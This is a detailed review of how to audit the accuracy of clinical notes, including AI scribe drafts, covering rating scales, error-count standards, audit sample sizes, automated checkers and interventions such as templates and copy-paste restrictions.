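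In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with hospital-course summaries. They split the summaries of 100 patients into 13,290 statements and had three clinicians check each one against the patient's notes. For short claims from AI-written summaries, the clinicians agreed 88.5% of the time. For claims that at least one of them called unsupported, agreement fell to 34.0%. If that figure is an average over pairs of clinicians, a two-to-one split would produce about the same number. The three rarely all agreed that a claim was unsupported.

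The work took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per judgment. At that pace, one clinician would need more than an hour to check a summary with 30 statements.

Some researchers avoid this work by comparing an AI note with a clinician's note on the same visit, but the clinician's note may itself be inaccurate. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the paper on software checkers that accompanies Fox's census, Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note. The averages were 10.7 per note in the UK collection and 7.1 in the US one. A stricter or looser audit would have produced different averages, but an AI scribe that correctly recorded what the clinician had missed would still lose points when compared with the clinician's note.

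### Why a quality score does not measure accuracy

Many evaluations of AI scribes use the PDQI-9, on which a rater scores a note from 1 to 5 for each of nine qualities, giving a total of 9 to 45. The note should be up-to-date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized (showing an understanding of the patient) and internally consistent.

Accuracy is only one of the nine items, so a note that scores 1 for accuracy and 5 for everything else gets 41 out of 45, or 91%. In the small outpatient trial reported in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, the AI notes had the higher total but the lower accuracy score.

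Even the accuracy item is a poor measure of how many errors a note contains. The Veterans Affairs reviewers in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* had transcripts to check the notes against, and they gave them an average of 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy. Yet fewer than half of the notes accurately reflected the issues that clinicians raised.

Raters may also disagree about the same note. Fox and colleagues cite a test of the PDQI-9 in which two raters scored each of 220 emergency department notes. Their total scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. One note received 18 points from one rater and 41 from the other. Another rater, who had not been present at the visits, thought accuracy was impossible to judge and gave every note a 4 for it.

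The scale's developers had found much better agreement (an intraclass correlation of 0.83). The emergency raters had no training in the scale and spent about three minutes on each note, while the developers' raters took seven to ten minutes and could read the patient's whole record. Training might therefore make scores more consistent, but raters would still need independent evidence to recognize a false sentence.

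Researchers have tried to adapt the scale to AI. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* added a question about whether hallucination was "present" or "absent" in a note. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, 82 respondents gave notes an average rating of 3.5 out of 5 for freedom from hallucination. That rating doesn't measure how many invented facts a typical note contained or whether any of them was dangerous.

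PDQI-9 scores are still useful for comparing how well notes read, especially if the same blinded raters score both groups. Counting facts is a better way to measure accuracy. *Use of Simulation Based on an Electronic Health Records Environment* calculated the share of facts in each human scribe's note that also appeared in a gold-standard note. This measure detects false additions. To measure omissions, an auditor has to calculate the share of facts in the gold-standard note that also appear in the scribe's note.

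### How the reviewer's instructions change the result

An error count depends on what counts as an error, and Fox and colleagues measured how much. They took 115 notes from their census, with 1,295 possible errors, and had the same model judge the same evidence twice under different instructions. The strict instruction was to reject a possible error if rejecting it was at all defensible. The lenient instruction was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if minor.

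| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with an upheld error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Second model, from another company | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle splits | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| First model | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing only the review instruction from strict to lenient raised the share of complaints upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. Changing the model while keeping the strict instruction roughly doubled the share of notes found to have an error. The lenient review kept every error the full strict panel had upheld and added 889 more. Many of the additions were matters of taste or convention. For example, strict reviewers upheld 4.3% of complaints that text was under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%.

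Fox and colleagues don't regard either result as the true rate. They also cite two research groups at companies that build scribes, which found the same effect in their own products. One group's rate of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when it stopped counting reasonable clinical inferences as errors. The other reported errors in 24.4% of notes when using an automated reviewer and in 6.2% when clinicians reviewed them unaided.

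A before-and-after audit therefore has to use the same standard both times. Suppose a hospital checks its notes in January with the second model in the table, introduces training, and checks again in June with the first model. The share of notes with an error could fall from 55% to 28% even if the training did nothing. An automatic software update between the two audits could have a similar effect.

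Scores can also depend on who grades the notes. Kim, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Medical Student Inpatient Documentation Through Feedback Using a Note Assessment Tool*, compared students' notes before and after feedback. One year, course directors graded the notes, and the average rose from 75% to 86%. The next year, ward doctors used the same checklist, and the average rose from 90% to 93%. The starting averages differed by 15 points, more than either class improved. Some of that gap could reflect real differences between the classes, but Kim and colleagues suspect that ward doctors were also reluctant to mark down students they worked with. Different ward doctors graded the notes written after feedback, so some of the three-point rise could have come from the change of grader.

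A simple precaution is to wait until both sets of notes are available, remove the dates, shuffle the notes and have the same people grade them under the same written rules. If the first audit is already finished, the graders can rescore some of its notes along with the new ones. Any change in those scores would show that the grading standard had drifted.

The standard for what counts as an error also affects catch rates. In a hypothetical audit, reviewers using a narrow definition find 40 errors in a set of drafts, of which clinicians had corrected 24, a catch rate of 60%. Reviewers using a broader definition find the same 40 errors plus 260 smaller ones, and clinicians had corrected 66 of the smaller ones. The catch rate falls to 90 out of 300, or 30%, even though the clinicians' review was the same.

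### Why edits do not measure review

Hospitals often have data on edit rate and edit distance (how much of the text clinicians changed) because the software can collect both automatically. The scribe company in the study by Taylor and colleagues used a version of edit distance that gives the number of changed words as a share of the finished note.

Suppose two doctors each receive a 200-word draft with the same wrong dose. One prevents a tenfold overdose by changing "50 mg" to "5 mg", a 0.5% edit. The other misses the error and deletes 100 words of accurate but tedious history, a 100% edit (100 deletions divided by 100 remaining words).

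Much routine editing resembles the second doctor's. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) compared scribe drafts with final notes and found that clinicians mainly deleted and consolidated text and made it sound more professional. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that, in the passages they replaced, clinicians added words expressing uncertainty more often than they removed them.

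A change from "pneumonia" to "possible pneumonia" corrects the draft if the doctor was unsure during the visit. If the doctor was certain, the change makes the note less accurate. An analyst who has only the draft and the final note can't tell which happened.

Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the shares of notes with heavy edits and with no edits, to get early warning if physicians become less vigilant. A sudden rise in unedited notes is a good reason to investigate, but it could also mean the AI drafts have improved. The hospital would have to check a sample of notes against their sources before blaming its doctors.

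### Comparing the source, the draft and the signed note

To measure review directly, an auditor needs three texts: the source, the unedited draft and the signed note. The comparison has four steps.

1. The hospital saves the source and the draft before the clinician edits anything. It has to plan this in advance if it normally deletes recordings after sign-off, as NHS England allows.
2. An auditor who has not seen the signed note compares the draft with the source and lists the errors, following written rules. An auditor who saw the edits first might look for errors only where the clinician had made changes, which would inflate the catch rate.
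3. The auditor looks up each listed error in the signed note and records whether the clinician removed it. The rules should say what to do if the clinician replaced one wrong dose with another. The safest choice is to count the error as still there.
4. The auditor compares the whole signed note with the source to find any errors the clinician added.

Here is an invented example of a visit about a cough:

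| Source | Unedited draft | Signed note | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient takes 5 mg of ramipril | "Ramipril 50 mg" | "Ramipril 5 mg" | Error removed |
| The doctor suggests an x-ray if the cough persists | "X-ray ordered" | "X-ray ordered" | Error left |
| The patient is allergic to penicillin | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Omission left |
| The cough began two weeks ago | "Cough for two weeks" | "Cough for two months" | Error added |
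| The patient sleeps well | "The patient reports that they are sleeping well" | "Sleeps well" | Change of style |

The draft had three errors, and the doctor removed one, so the catch rate is 33%. The signed note also has three errors, because the doctor left two and added one. The doctor changed three of the draft's four statements, so the review would have looked thorough if measured by edits.

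Comparing only two of the three texts limits what a study can show. Comparing the draft with the signed note shows what the clinician changed, comparing the source with the draft shows what the software got wrong, and comparing the source with the signed note shows how accurate the final record is. Fox and colleagues compared only sources and drafts in their census, and they call a study of what reviewers catch the obvious next step. The pediatric emergency trial, which found catch rates of 82% and 27%, is the closest to a full comparison so far.

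Clinicians sometimes add true facts that are not in the source, such as something they remember from last year. Chung's team used a separate label, "not addressed," for statements that the chart neither supported nor contradicted. An audit of signed notes needs a similar category, and the auditor can ask the clinician about those statements instead of counting them as errors.

Clinicians may also delete an error without noticing it, such as when they cut a whole paragraph to save space. Auditors can estimate how often this happens by counting how many true statements were removed too. If clinicians removed 40% of the false statements and 35% of the true ones, they were mostly shortening the note. If instead they removed only 5% of the true ones, they were probably checking the note for errors.

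The measured catch rate also depends on which errors the auditor finds. If the auditor overlooks subtle errors, which clinicians are also more likely to miss, the measured rate will probably be too high. Having two auditors work separately and combining their lists would reduce this bias, but the combined list would still be incomplete.

### How many notes an audit needs

The precision of a catch rate depends on the number of errors, which is smaller than the number of notes if most drafts are clean. For a rate *p*, the number of errors needed for a 95% interval of plus or minus *d* is approximately

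*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

To estimate a catch rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, auditors need about 96 errors (3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01). If one draft in three contains an error, as in Fox's census, that takes roughly 300 notes.

This calculation counts one error per flawed note, because errors in the same note are not independent. A doctor who skims a note will tend to miss all of them. If a draft has several errors, the auditors should choose one at random or by a rule they set before seeing the signed version, such as "the most serious".

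Other goals require larger samples:

| Goal | Errors needed | Notes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate to within 10 points | 96 | About 300 |
| Catch rate to within 5 points | 384 | About 1,150 |
| Catch rate to within 10 points, potentially serious errors only | 96 | About 1,800 |
| An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% | About 390 in each period | About 1,200 in each period |

The figure for serious errors uses the rate that Taylor and colleagues reported, 5.3% of drafts. All four rows assume that whether a clinician catches one error is unrelated to whether the same clinician catches the next, which is unlikely. If each clinician contributes ten errors, and the correlation between catching one and catching another is 0.1, the required sample nearly doubles (1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9), from 300 notes to about 550 in the first row. It is therefore better to audit a few notes from each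 of many clinicians than many notes from a few.

Small audits also give imprecise estimates of the error rate in the drafts themselves. Fox and colleagues reviewed 115 notes again and found an error rate of 27.8%, with a 95% interval from 20.5% to 36.6%. They warn that a sample of this size can't distinguish two products whose error rates differ by ten percentage points.

### Planting errors in real drafts

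Researchers can plant errors in drafts instead of searching for them. They then know what was wrong with each draft, can include rare but dangerous errors, and can give every clinician the same test. In a simulation, such as Biro's experiment, a missed error harms nobody. But clinicians may behave differently when the patient is invented, so researchers might consider planting errors in the real drafts clinicians review at work.

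Such a study raises an ethical problem because some of the planted errors will probably get through. If clinicians catch half of them, the other half could enter real patients' records. To prevent this, the software could hold each test note when the clinician signs it, reveal the planted error and remove it before anyone else can read the note. Even then, a clinician might act on the false statement before signing, for example by telling the patient about a test result that doesn't exist. The hold could also fail, or delay a note that a colleague urgently needs.

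Clinicians can consent in advance to receive test drafts without knowing which ones they are. Knowing about the test will probably make them more careful, so the measured catch rate may be too high. The risk to patients is harder to justify, because they gain little from a false statement in their own draft. An ethics committee would have to decide whether patients must consent as well, and which errors are too dangerous to plant at all. Planting a wrong drug dose or leaving out an allergy is hard to defend in a live record, but those are the errors for which a hospital most needs a catch rate.

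A safer design would show clinicians the altered draft in a test copy of the EHR soon after the visit, and give them the unaltered draft for the real record. They would still remember a real patient, and any error they missed would stay in the test system. However, they would have to review two drafts of the same visit. For routine monitoring, auditors can instead look for errors that drafts already contain. This adds no risk, provided that the auditors report the errors so that someone can correct the record.

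Planting an omission is also technically difficult, because notes repeat information. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, 44% of their attempts failed a later check, mostly because the fact remained in some form or the note no longer read naturally. If a researcher deletes an allergy from the history but leaves it in the plan, the note can't test whether a clinician notices a missing allergy.

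### Automated checkers

Software could make these audits much cheaper. Chung's system, VeriFact, breaks a summary into separate statements, searches the patient's record for the facts most relevant to each, and has a language model decide whether those facts support the statement. Fox and colleagues report that, in the version published in a journal, the best configuration agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements in AI-written summaries (95% interval 92.3 to 94.0%).

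That is close to the agreement between clinicians, but when most statements are supported, a checker can have high overall agreement and still miss many unsupported ones. In one example from Chung and colleagues, VeriFact judged 27 of a summary's 30 statements to be supported. If those judgments were right, a checker that approved every statement would agree with clinicians on 90% of them and catch no errors. A hospital should therefore measure what share of unsupported statements a checker finds and how often it flags supported ones.

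VeriFact also treats the chart as true. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that charts contain outdated copied text, and that an error can persist in old notes after a clinician has corrected it in a newer one. VeriFact would therefore accept the pneumonia patient's copied "lungs clear" as supported by the chart.

Checkers may also be less reliable on signed notes than on drafts. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) explain in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, the dataset that accompanies the study, that the doctors who wrote the original summaries knew things that were missing from the available notes. The earlier paper warns that if a doctor edits a draft and adds such information, the software's agreement with clinicians could fall from about 89% toward 79%. When comparing the three texts, the software could then mistake a doctor's true additions for new errors.

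VeriFact doesn't check for omissions, and the checkers that Fox and colleagues tested performed close to chance at detecting them. The team also tested the checker that Composo, the lead author's company, uses in its own evaluations. They compared its verdicts on each flawed note and the matching correct note, counting a tie as half a success, so guessing would score 50%. The checker scored 89% when the error was added or altered content and 52% when it was an omission.

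Detection improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note. Fox's team tested two versions of this method. The version that performed the steps separately caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. The version that combined the steps in a single request to the model caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

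Suppose a hospital ran each version on 1,000 notes, of which 154 had an omission, the proportion in Fox's census:

| Version | Notes with an omission caught | Notes with an omission missed | Complete notes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 38 | 116 | 23 |
| Single request | 57 | 97 | 52 |

Real results could be worse, because the settings that worked on the test notes did not transfer to notes from commercial scribes. A hospital would first have to adjust the checker on its own notes, which requires people to identify some that are complete. Both versions also missed omissions when the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, such as a finding left out of the examination section but mentioned in the diagnosis. The written rules for auditors should specify whether this counts as an omission before the count begins.

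## Which audits and other interventions have made notes more accurate?

Hospitals have tried to improve notes by auditing them, redesigning templates, limiting copying and having other people check them. Most studies measured how long the notes were or whether they contained certain items, and very few compared the notes with independent evidence. The clearest gains in accuracy were in medication lists, which pharmacists can check with the patient and the patient's usual pharmacy.

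A note can become more complete without becoming more accurate. If a template adds "nonsmoker" to every note unless the doctor changes it, an audit will find that every note includes smoking status, even if the entry is wrong for one patient in five. A shorter note isn't necessarily more accurate either, because the doctor may have removed an outdated paragraph or the only mention of an allergy.

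### Medication lists and dictated notes

*Strategies for improving physician documentation in the emergency department* (Lorenzetti, Quan and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 19 studies from a search that ended in March 2015. Most of the studies counted how many required items a chart contained. Only three measured the accuracy of what doctors recorded, two in medication histories and one in dictated notes. The only randomized trial tested a commercial template and measured treatment time, billing and doctors' satisfaction.

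In one of the medication studies, De Winter and colleagues gave doctors at a Belgian hospital a short list of questions to ask about prescription and nonprescription drugs. Pharmacy staff interviewed the patients separately to establish which drugs they were taking. Doctors left out 17% of the drugs before they had the questions and 9% when they used them. The groups were large (798 before and 924 after), so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But the study had no comparison group over the same 14 weeks, and about half of the omissions remained.

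Vasileff and colleagues had pharmacists at an Australian hospital write the medication history before the doctor saw the patient. The patients were older people who took at least four drugs, and the pharmacists confirmed each list with the patient's usual pharmacy. When doctors took the history, 78.6% of patients had an unintended discrepancy, compared with 3.3% when pharmacists took it. Missed doses of patients' regular drugs fell from an average of about one per patient to none.

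That is by far the largest improvement in the review, but the two groups had only 45 and 29 patients. Pharmacists also did the job in place of doctors, so the study doesn't show whether doctors can learn to do it better. The pharmacists had more time for the task and a second source to consult, and the study can't separate the effects of these two advantages.

The third study, by Zick and Olsen (2001), compared 47 documents from a traditional transcription service with 47 that a doctor dictated to speech recognition software. The service got 99.7% of the words right and the software 98.5%. In a 500-word note, the service would get one or two words wrong and the software seven or eight. Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, so the software's figure is out of date. Word accuracy also counts a missing "no" the same as a missing "the," although only the missing "no" could reverse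 a diagnosis.

### Audit with feedback

Feedback can quickly get doctors to record a particular item more often. In a study included in Lorenzetti's review, Hanson and colleagues audited head-injury charts at two British teaching hospitals for the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard score of how conscious a patient is. Junior doctors had recorded it in 40% of charts before feedback, 80% after one round of individual and group feedback, and 88% after a second. The rate was 90% in a final audit at least nine weeks after the second round. Hanson's team did not check whether the scores were correct.

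In another study in the review, feedback was meant to support billing rather than improve accuracy. Billing coders emailed emergency doctors whose charts didn't contain enough detail to charge for critical care. The share of intensive-care admissions with a recorded critical care time rose from 18% to 64%. Doctors may have started recording time they had always spent, but nobody checked the minutes against what happened at the bedside.

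*Standardized Neonatal ICU Progress Note Template and Feedback System* (Butt, Varghese and colleagues, 2024) covers progress notes in intensive care, where Grattan and colleagues found many copying errors. A hospital in Abu Dhabi combined a new template, weekly reminders and one-to-one feedback. The team chose seven key points and audited 30 notes from before the changes, then 45 notes in each of three cycles between October 2022 and July 2023.

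| Key point | Notes that met it before | Notes that met it in the final cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Organized by active problem | 7% | 100% |
| Only approved abbreviations | 0% | 58% |
| No redundant text | 30% | 84% |
| Consistent information | 40% | 80% |
| Past events updated | 36% | 87% |
| Physical examination updated | 66% | 70% |
| Daily plan updated | 73% | 93% |

Overall compliance rose from about 35% to 81%, but about two thirds of that improvement was in the form of the notes. Compliance on the three points about form (organization, abbreviations and redundancy) rose from 12% to 81%, while compliance on the four points about content rose from 54% to 83%.

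Documentation of the physical examination barely improved, and the small change could easily be due to chance. Even a larger improvement would have been hard to interpret, because a doctor can update the entry with a false finding, or examine a baby carefully and find nothing new to write. Butt and colleagues do not describe checking any of the seven points against orders or test results.

Compliance stayed between 78% and 81% in all three cycles, even though residents rotated through the unit. The team ran orientation sessions for new arrivals and wrote them a teaching manual. The steady compliance is encouraging, but the reminders and audits continued throughout, and the team did not follow the notes after those measures ended.

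Medical students' notes also scored higher after feedback in a study of 257 students by Kim and colleagues. Each student received feedback halfway through a ten-week rotation and submitted another note at the end. The study had no control group, and five more weeks on the wards could have improved the notes without feedback. The checklist takes seven to nine minutes and requires no knowledge of the patient, so it is practical for teaching, but someone using it without that knowledge can't detect a plausible false statement.

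Teaching without feedback appears less effective. In Lorenzetti and colleagues' review, a one-hour lecture on legal liability did not clearly change how often pediatric residents recorded three specific findings. In another study, education and reminders did not significantly improve notes on children with asthma, but a compulsory form introduced afterward improved the recording of 8 of 19 items.

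### An audit that made some items worse

An audit can also draw doctors' attention away from things they already record well. In *Assessing the Quality of Operative Notes in the Orthopedic Surgery Department*, Alnour, Hussien and colleagues (2025) checked 23 operation notes at a Sudanese hospital for 14 items that the Royal College of Surgeons recommends. The department then introduced a template, training, posters and feedback from senior staff. Three months later, the team checked another 23 notes.

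| Item | Notes that recorded it before | Notes that recorded it after |
|---|---|---|
| Anesthetist's name | 1 | 19 |
| Expected blood loss | 3 | 19 |
| Preventive antibiotics | 2 | 16 |
| Complications | 12 | 21 |
| Tissue removed, added or altered | 20 | 15 |
| Prosthesis used | 20 | 6 |

The share of notes that identified the prosthesis fell from 87% to 26%. This detail may matter more than the anesthetist's name, because a surgeon who has to replace the prosthesis years later needs to know which one the patient has. In all, five items improved, one stayed the same and eight got worse, most of them by only one to three notes.

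Alnour and colleagues suggest that staff were overloaded with new requirements, or that the template's layout hid the field for the prosthesis. It may also be that fewer of the later operations involved an implant. The audit used all 23 notes as the denominator each time, so a note about an operation with no implant would have counted as a failure. Checking the notes against the operating room's record of implants would have shown whether this was the reason.

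The published averages don't show how much individual items improved or worsened. The article reports that average compliance rose from 82.0% to 83.4%, but the figures for its 14 items average 71.4% before and 81.1% after. Either way, a hospital that looked only at the average would conclude that the notes had improved and might not notice the missing implants.

The interventions in two older studies from Lorenzetti's review had similar side effects. A template for head and spine injuries led doctors to record the time of the incident and the medical history more often, but the treatment plan less often. Reminder cards and chart labels made many details about children's injuries more likely to be recorded, but the share of charts that mentioned prevention measures fell from 21.4% to 12.1%.

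### Templates that import less

Templates added much of the bulk in electronic notes, but they can also be designed to reduce it. *A Prescription for Note Bloat* (Kahn, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) tested one such template at four US teaching hospitals. It prompted interns to state that they had reviewed the day's laboratory results and to type the relevant ones, so the note did not import every result. It left the physical examination as free text, with no default findings such as "lungs clear". Interns and their supervisors attended a lecture on problems with electronic notes, and the hospitals encouraged but did not require interns to use the template.

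Senior doctors graded 200 notes from the autumn of 2013 and 199 from the following spring. The spring notes were about 25% shorter, and interns signed them more than an hour earlier in the day. The share of notes that included only relevant results rose from 29% to 63%. The share copied from another physician fell from 14% to 5%, but this change was not statistically significant.

The average rating for accuracy rose from 3.8 to 4.1 out of 5. The graders could open the patient's record, so they could judge accuracy better than someone who saw only the note. But they rated accuracy on a scale instead of counting errors, they knew which notes were written after the change, and some of them had helped run the project. They also agreed poorly with one another (the intraclass correlation for the total PDQI-9 score was 0.14).

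All nine PDQI-9 items rose by 0.3 or 0.4 points, so graders may have responded to a general impression of a tidier note. Interns also had several more months of experience by the spring. Kahn and colleagues point out that spring notes that used the template scored higher than those that didn't. However, interns chose whether to use it, and the more careful ones may have been more willing to try something new.

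Ratings improved on all nine items at the two Californian hospitals that had designed the template, where interns used it in at least 90% of notes. At the University of Iowa, interns used it in 79% of notes and no item improved significantly. Kahn's team suggests that the template suited its designers' own hospitals better, or that some lectures were more effective than others.

*Novel Note Templates to Enhance Signal and Reduce Noise in Medical Documentation* (Feldman, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) describes a template at three New York hospital campuses that takes the same idea further and imports very little. Each section has links that open the relevant data beside the note, and the clinician reads the data and types what matters. The links disappear when the clinician publishes the note. The template also displays temporary reminders, for example to plan the switch from intravenous antibiotics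 when a patient is about to go home.

In the three months after the March 2021 launch, clinicians used the templates for 67% of general medicine notes. Progress notes written with them were 45% shorter than notes from the previous November, and admission notes were 31% shorter. Feldman and colleagues measured only length and use, and called for research on quality and patient outcomes.

Requiring clinicians to type laboratory results instead of linking them automatically could make notes more or less accurate. A clinician who has to look up today's potassium is less likely to sign a note containing results they haven't read. But they could type 3.4 instead of 4.3, an error that an automatic link avoids. An audit could easily check the typed values against the laboratory system.

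Templates can also prompt doctors for facts they tend to forget. At a British hospital in Lorenzetti's review, a printed form for admitting children raised the average number of core details recorded from 17.6 to 24 out of 25, while the average note shrank from 184 words to 144. Breithaupt, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of prompting in a randomized study in *Education Research*, assigning 23 neurology residents to use standard templates for some conditions and their own templates for others.

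The standard templates improved the recording of three items in particular. Notes on epilepsy recorded whether the patient was driving in 92% of visits with the template, compared with 53% without it. Notes on Parkinson's disease covered movement problems caused by medication in 95% of visits with the template and 50% without it, and notes on headache covered lifestyle changes in 77% with it and 21% without it. Most other items differed little, and residents saved no time.

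Breithaupt and colleagues did not check whether notes that recorded a patient's driving status recorded it correctly, though residents said the templates led them to ask patients more questions. The result could also be biased despite the randomization, because residents used their assigned template in only about half of the eligible visits, and the main analysis left out visits where they forgot. If they tended to forget on hectic days, the template notes came disproportionately from calmer days.

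Doctors can also avoid templates and copying by speaking their notes, but this did not improve accuracy ratings in a trial of hospital progress notes. *Using voice to create inpatient progress notes* compared 100 notes from doctors who had a voice system with 100 from a control group. The average accuracy rating was 3.52 out of 5 in both groups.

### Refusing to save a repetitive note

*Restricted use of copy and paste in electronic health records*, by Cheng, Wu and colleagues, describes a rule that a large teaching hospital in Taipei introduced in July 2016. The computer would not save a progress note that was more than 70% similar to earlier documents. The hospital checked a tenth of its inpatient notes each month to monitor copying.

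| Period | Copying rate | Patients readmitted within 14 days for the same disease |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2016, before the rule | 35.7% | 3.46% |
| July 2016 to May 2017 | 26.6% | 2.68% |
| June to September 2017 | 22.8% | 0.86% |
| September 2017 to December 2018 | 21.8% | 0.81% |

Over the whole period after the rule, copying averaged 23.7% and readmissions averaged 1.5%. That would be about 20 fewer readmissions per 1,000 discharges, a surprisingly large benefit for a rule about how doctors write notes. In-hospital deaths and length of stay did not change.

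The timing does not fit a simple explanation in which less copying reduced readmissions. Copying fell most in the first 11 months, by 9 percentage points, while readmissions fell by less than 1 point. The largest drop in readmissions came in the summer of 2017, when average copying was only about 4 points lower than in the previous period and was rising from month to month. Cheng and colleagues report that the hospital began using electronic medication notes for inpatients in 2017. Better medication records could have prevented some readmissions whether or not doctors copied less.

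The before-and-after difference can't be credited to the rule alone, because the study had no comparison hospital and copying was already falling by about 2% a month in the six months before the rule, while the hospital was educating staff about the coming change. If that decline had continued, copying would have averaged about 25% over the next two and a half years, close to the 23.7% the hospital recorded. But six months is too short to establish a trend, so the rule may well have been what kept copying down.

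Grattan and colleagues cite the Taipei study when they write that banning copy-paste has not been a durable way to curb it. Copying did rise for about three months after the first year, but its average in every later period was well below the starting level, through the end of the data in December 2018. These results are better evidence that a restriction can have a lasting effect on copying than that it prevents harm.

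Cheng's team did not check whether the notes became more accurate. Doctors can satisfy a similarity rule by rewording an outdated sentence, and they may make new mistakes when they retype a correct one. The rule can also reject notes with little pasted text, like the invented note about an infected leg. The restriction seems to have slowed doctors down at first. The share of discharge summaries they finished within three days fell from 93.7% to 90.6% in the first 11 months, then mostly recovered.

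### Making copied text visible

A gentler approach is to let doctors copy but show readers what they copied. Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR*, report the recommendations of a group of clinicians, software vendors and safety experts. The group reviewed 51 publications and 12 reported safety events, and recommended that hospitals and vendors:

- make copied text easy to identify
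- make its source readily available
- train staff adequately
- regularly monitor and assess copying

The first two could have helped in a case that Tsou and colleagues describe. For five and a half weeks, doctors kept copying a statement that a comatose patient was two days past surgery. A physician who believed it told the family that the patient had just had an operation, and never regained their trust. A label with the sentence's original date would have shown that the statement was out of date.

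In another case, an admission note stated that a cancer patient who had previously had a blood clot in the lung should receive heparin to prevent another. Nobody ordered the drug. Doctors copied the statement for five days, and the patient had a new clot shortly after going home. Highlighting would have shown that the sentence was copied, and a link would have led to the same sentence in the admission note. Only the orders or the medication record could have shown that the patient was not getting heparin.

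The recommendations rest on expert judgment about known problems, not on trials. ECRI Institute, a safety organization involved in the project, later announced that usability testing supported them. The testing found that information can lose its integrity when clinicians find, copy, interpret or reuse it. This finding helps explain where errors arise, but not how many of them highlighting would prevent. The updated version of the Joint Commission's *Preventing copy-and-paste errors in EHRs* (2015) also draws on the group's work. The Joint Commission accredits many US hospitals, but this document is advice, not a standard they must meet.

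Giving clinicians a way to see where text came from may not be enough to prevent copied errors. The intensive care unit in Grattan's study used Epic, which can display the source of text, but residents still signed off on many copied errors.

Grattan and colleagues propose telling clinicians what share of their notes is copied, alongside other performance figures. This could miss the main problem, because in their data a larger copied share was associated only with temporal errors, the least common kind. A doctor could copy much less and still leave a new antibiotic out of the plan. Feedback about specific errors would be harder to produce but more directly useful.

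### Corrections from patients

Many patients in Bell's survey had found mistakes in their notes. For the record to become accurate, the patient then has to report the mistake, someone has to decide whether the patient is right, and the correction has to reach the copies in later notes.

A survey can't show how often that whole process works. A hospital could test it by inviting a randomly chosen half of its patients to review their notes, then checking both groups' records against interviews and pharmacy data several months later. It should count every invited patient, including those who never open their notes, because if only a fifth accept, the invitation will do little to improve the other patients' records.

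### Comparison groups, follow-up and independent checks

The newer studies vary widely in how long they followed the notes, and most compared a hospital only with its own past.

| Study | Compared with | Last measurement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butt and colleagues | Earlier notes from the same unit | Nine months after the first post-change audit began | Key points met |
| Alnour and colleagues | Earlier notes from the same department | Three months after the changes | Items present |
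| Kim and colleagues | The same students' earlier notes | Five weeks after feedback | Checklist score |
| Kahn and colleagues | Earlier notes from the same hospitals | Later in the same academic year | Ratings, length |
| Feldman and colleagues | Earlier notes from the same hospitals | Three months after launch | Length, template use |
| Breithaupt and colleagues | Residents assigned to other templates | End of a one-year study | Items present, time |
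| Cheng and colleagues | The same hospital's earlier records | 30 months after the rule | Copying, readmissions |

None of these seven studies reported how many statements were false when checked against orders, recordings or patients' own accounts. Kahn's study came closest, because its graders could consult the chart. Of the 26 studies, the three older ones in Lorenzetti's review measured correctness directly, and one of those counted only words.

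The 26 studies don't cover all the research, so the exact proportion means little. But they include the kinds of projects that hospitals run most often, and a hospital that copies one can be more confident of getting fuller or shorter notes than of getting more accurate ones.

### Which approaches could improve the review of AI drafts?

Most studies of AI drafts with known errors, such as Biro's experiment and the pediatric emergency trial, measured how many errors clinicians caught but didn't test ways to help them catch more. CARE tested software that flagged possible problems, but editing reduced omissions by about the same amount with or without the flags. With only three clinicians, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives no reason to assume that flags improve final documents.

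Audit with feedback should also work for AI drafts if the feedback is about errors that reached the signed note. An auditor who compares the source, the draft and the signed note can show a doctor a specific error they missed, such as a wrong dose. Feedback about edit rates would take much less work, but like the billing emails, it could produce more of what the hospital counts, in this case edits. The physicians in Biro's study edited many of the flawed replies but still left the errors in.

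The Sudanese audit is a reason to keep measuring errors that doctors get no feedback on. If a hospital tells its doctors about wrong doses, they may check doses more carefully and allergies less. The follow-up audit should therefore count both kinds of error, in a sample much larger than 23 notes.

De Winter's list of questions is a promising model for catching omissions. Before opening the draft, a clinician could answer a few short questions from memory, such as which drugs changed and which tests the patient needs. The clinician could then check the draft against those answers, instead of having to notice a gap in fluent text. This would take time at every visit, so a trial should measure how long clinicians spend on it as well as what they catch.

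Feldman's links could also help reviewers. If the medication record opened beside the draft's medication list, a reviewer could see that the hypothetical pneumonia patient was taking apixaban. The links would not help a reviewer check "lungs clear." A hospital could test the links by giving them to randomly chosen clinicians. It should analyze all clinicians in their assigned groups, whether or not they used the links, because Breithaupt's study shows that people forget to use a new tool, and the tool doesn't help on those visits.

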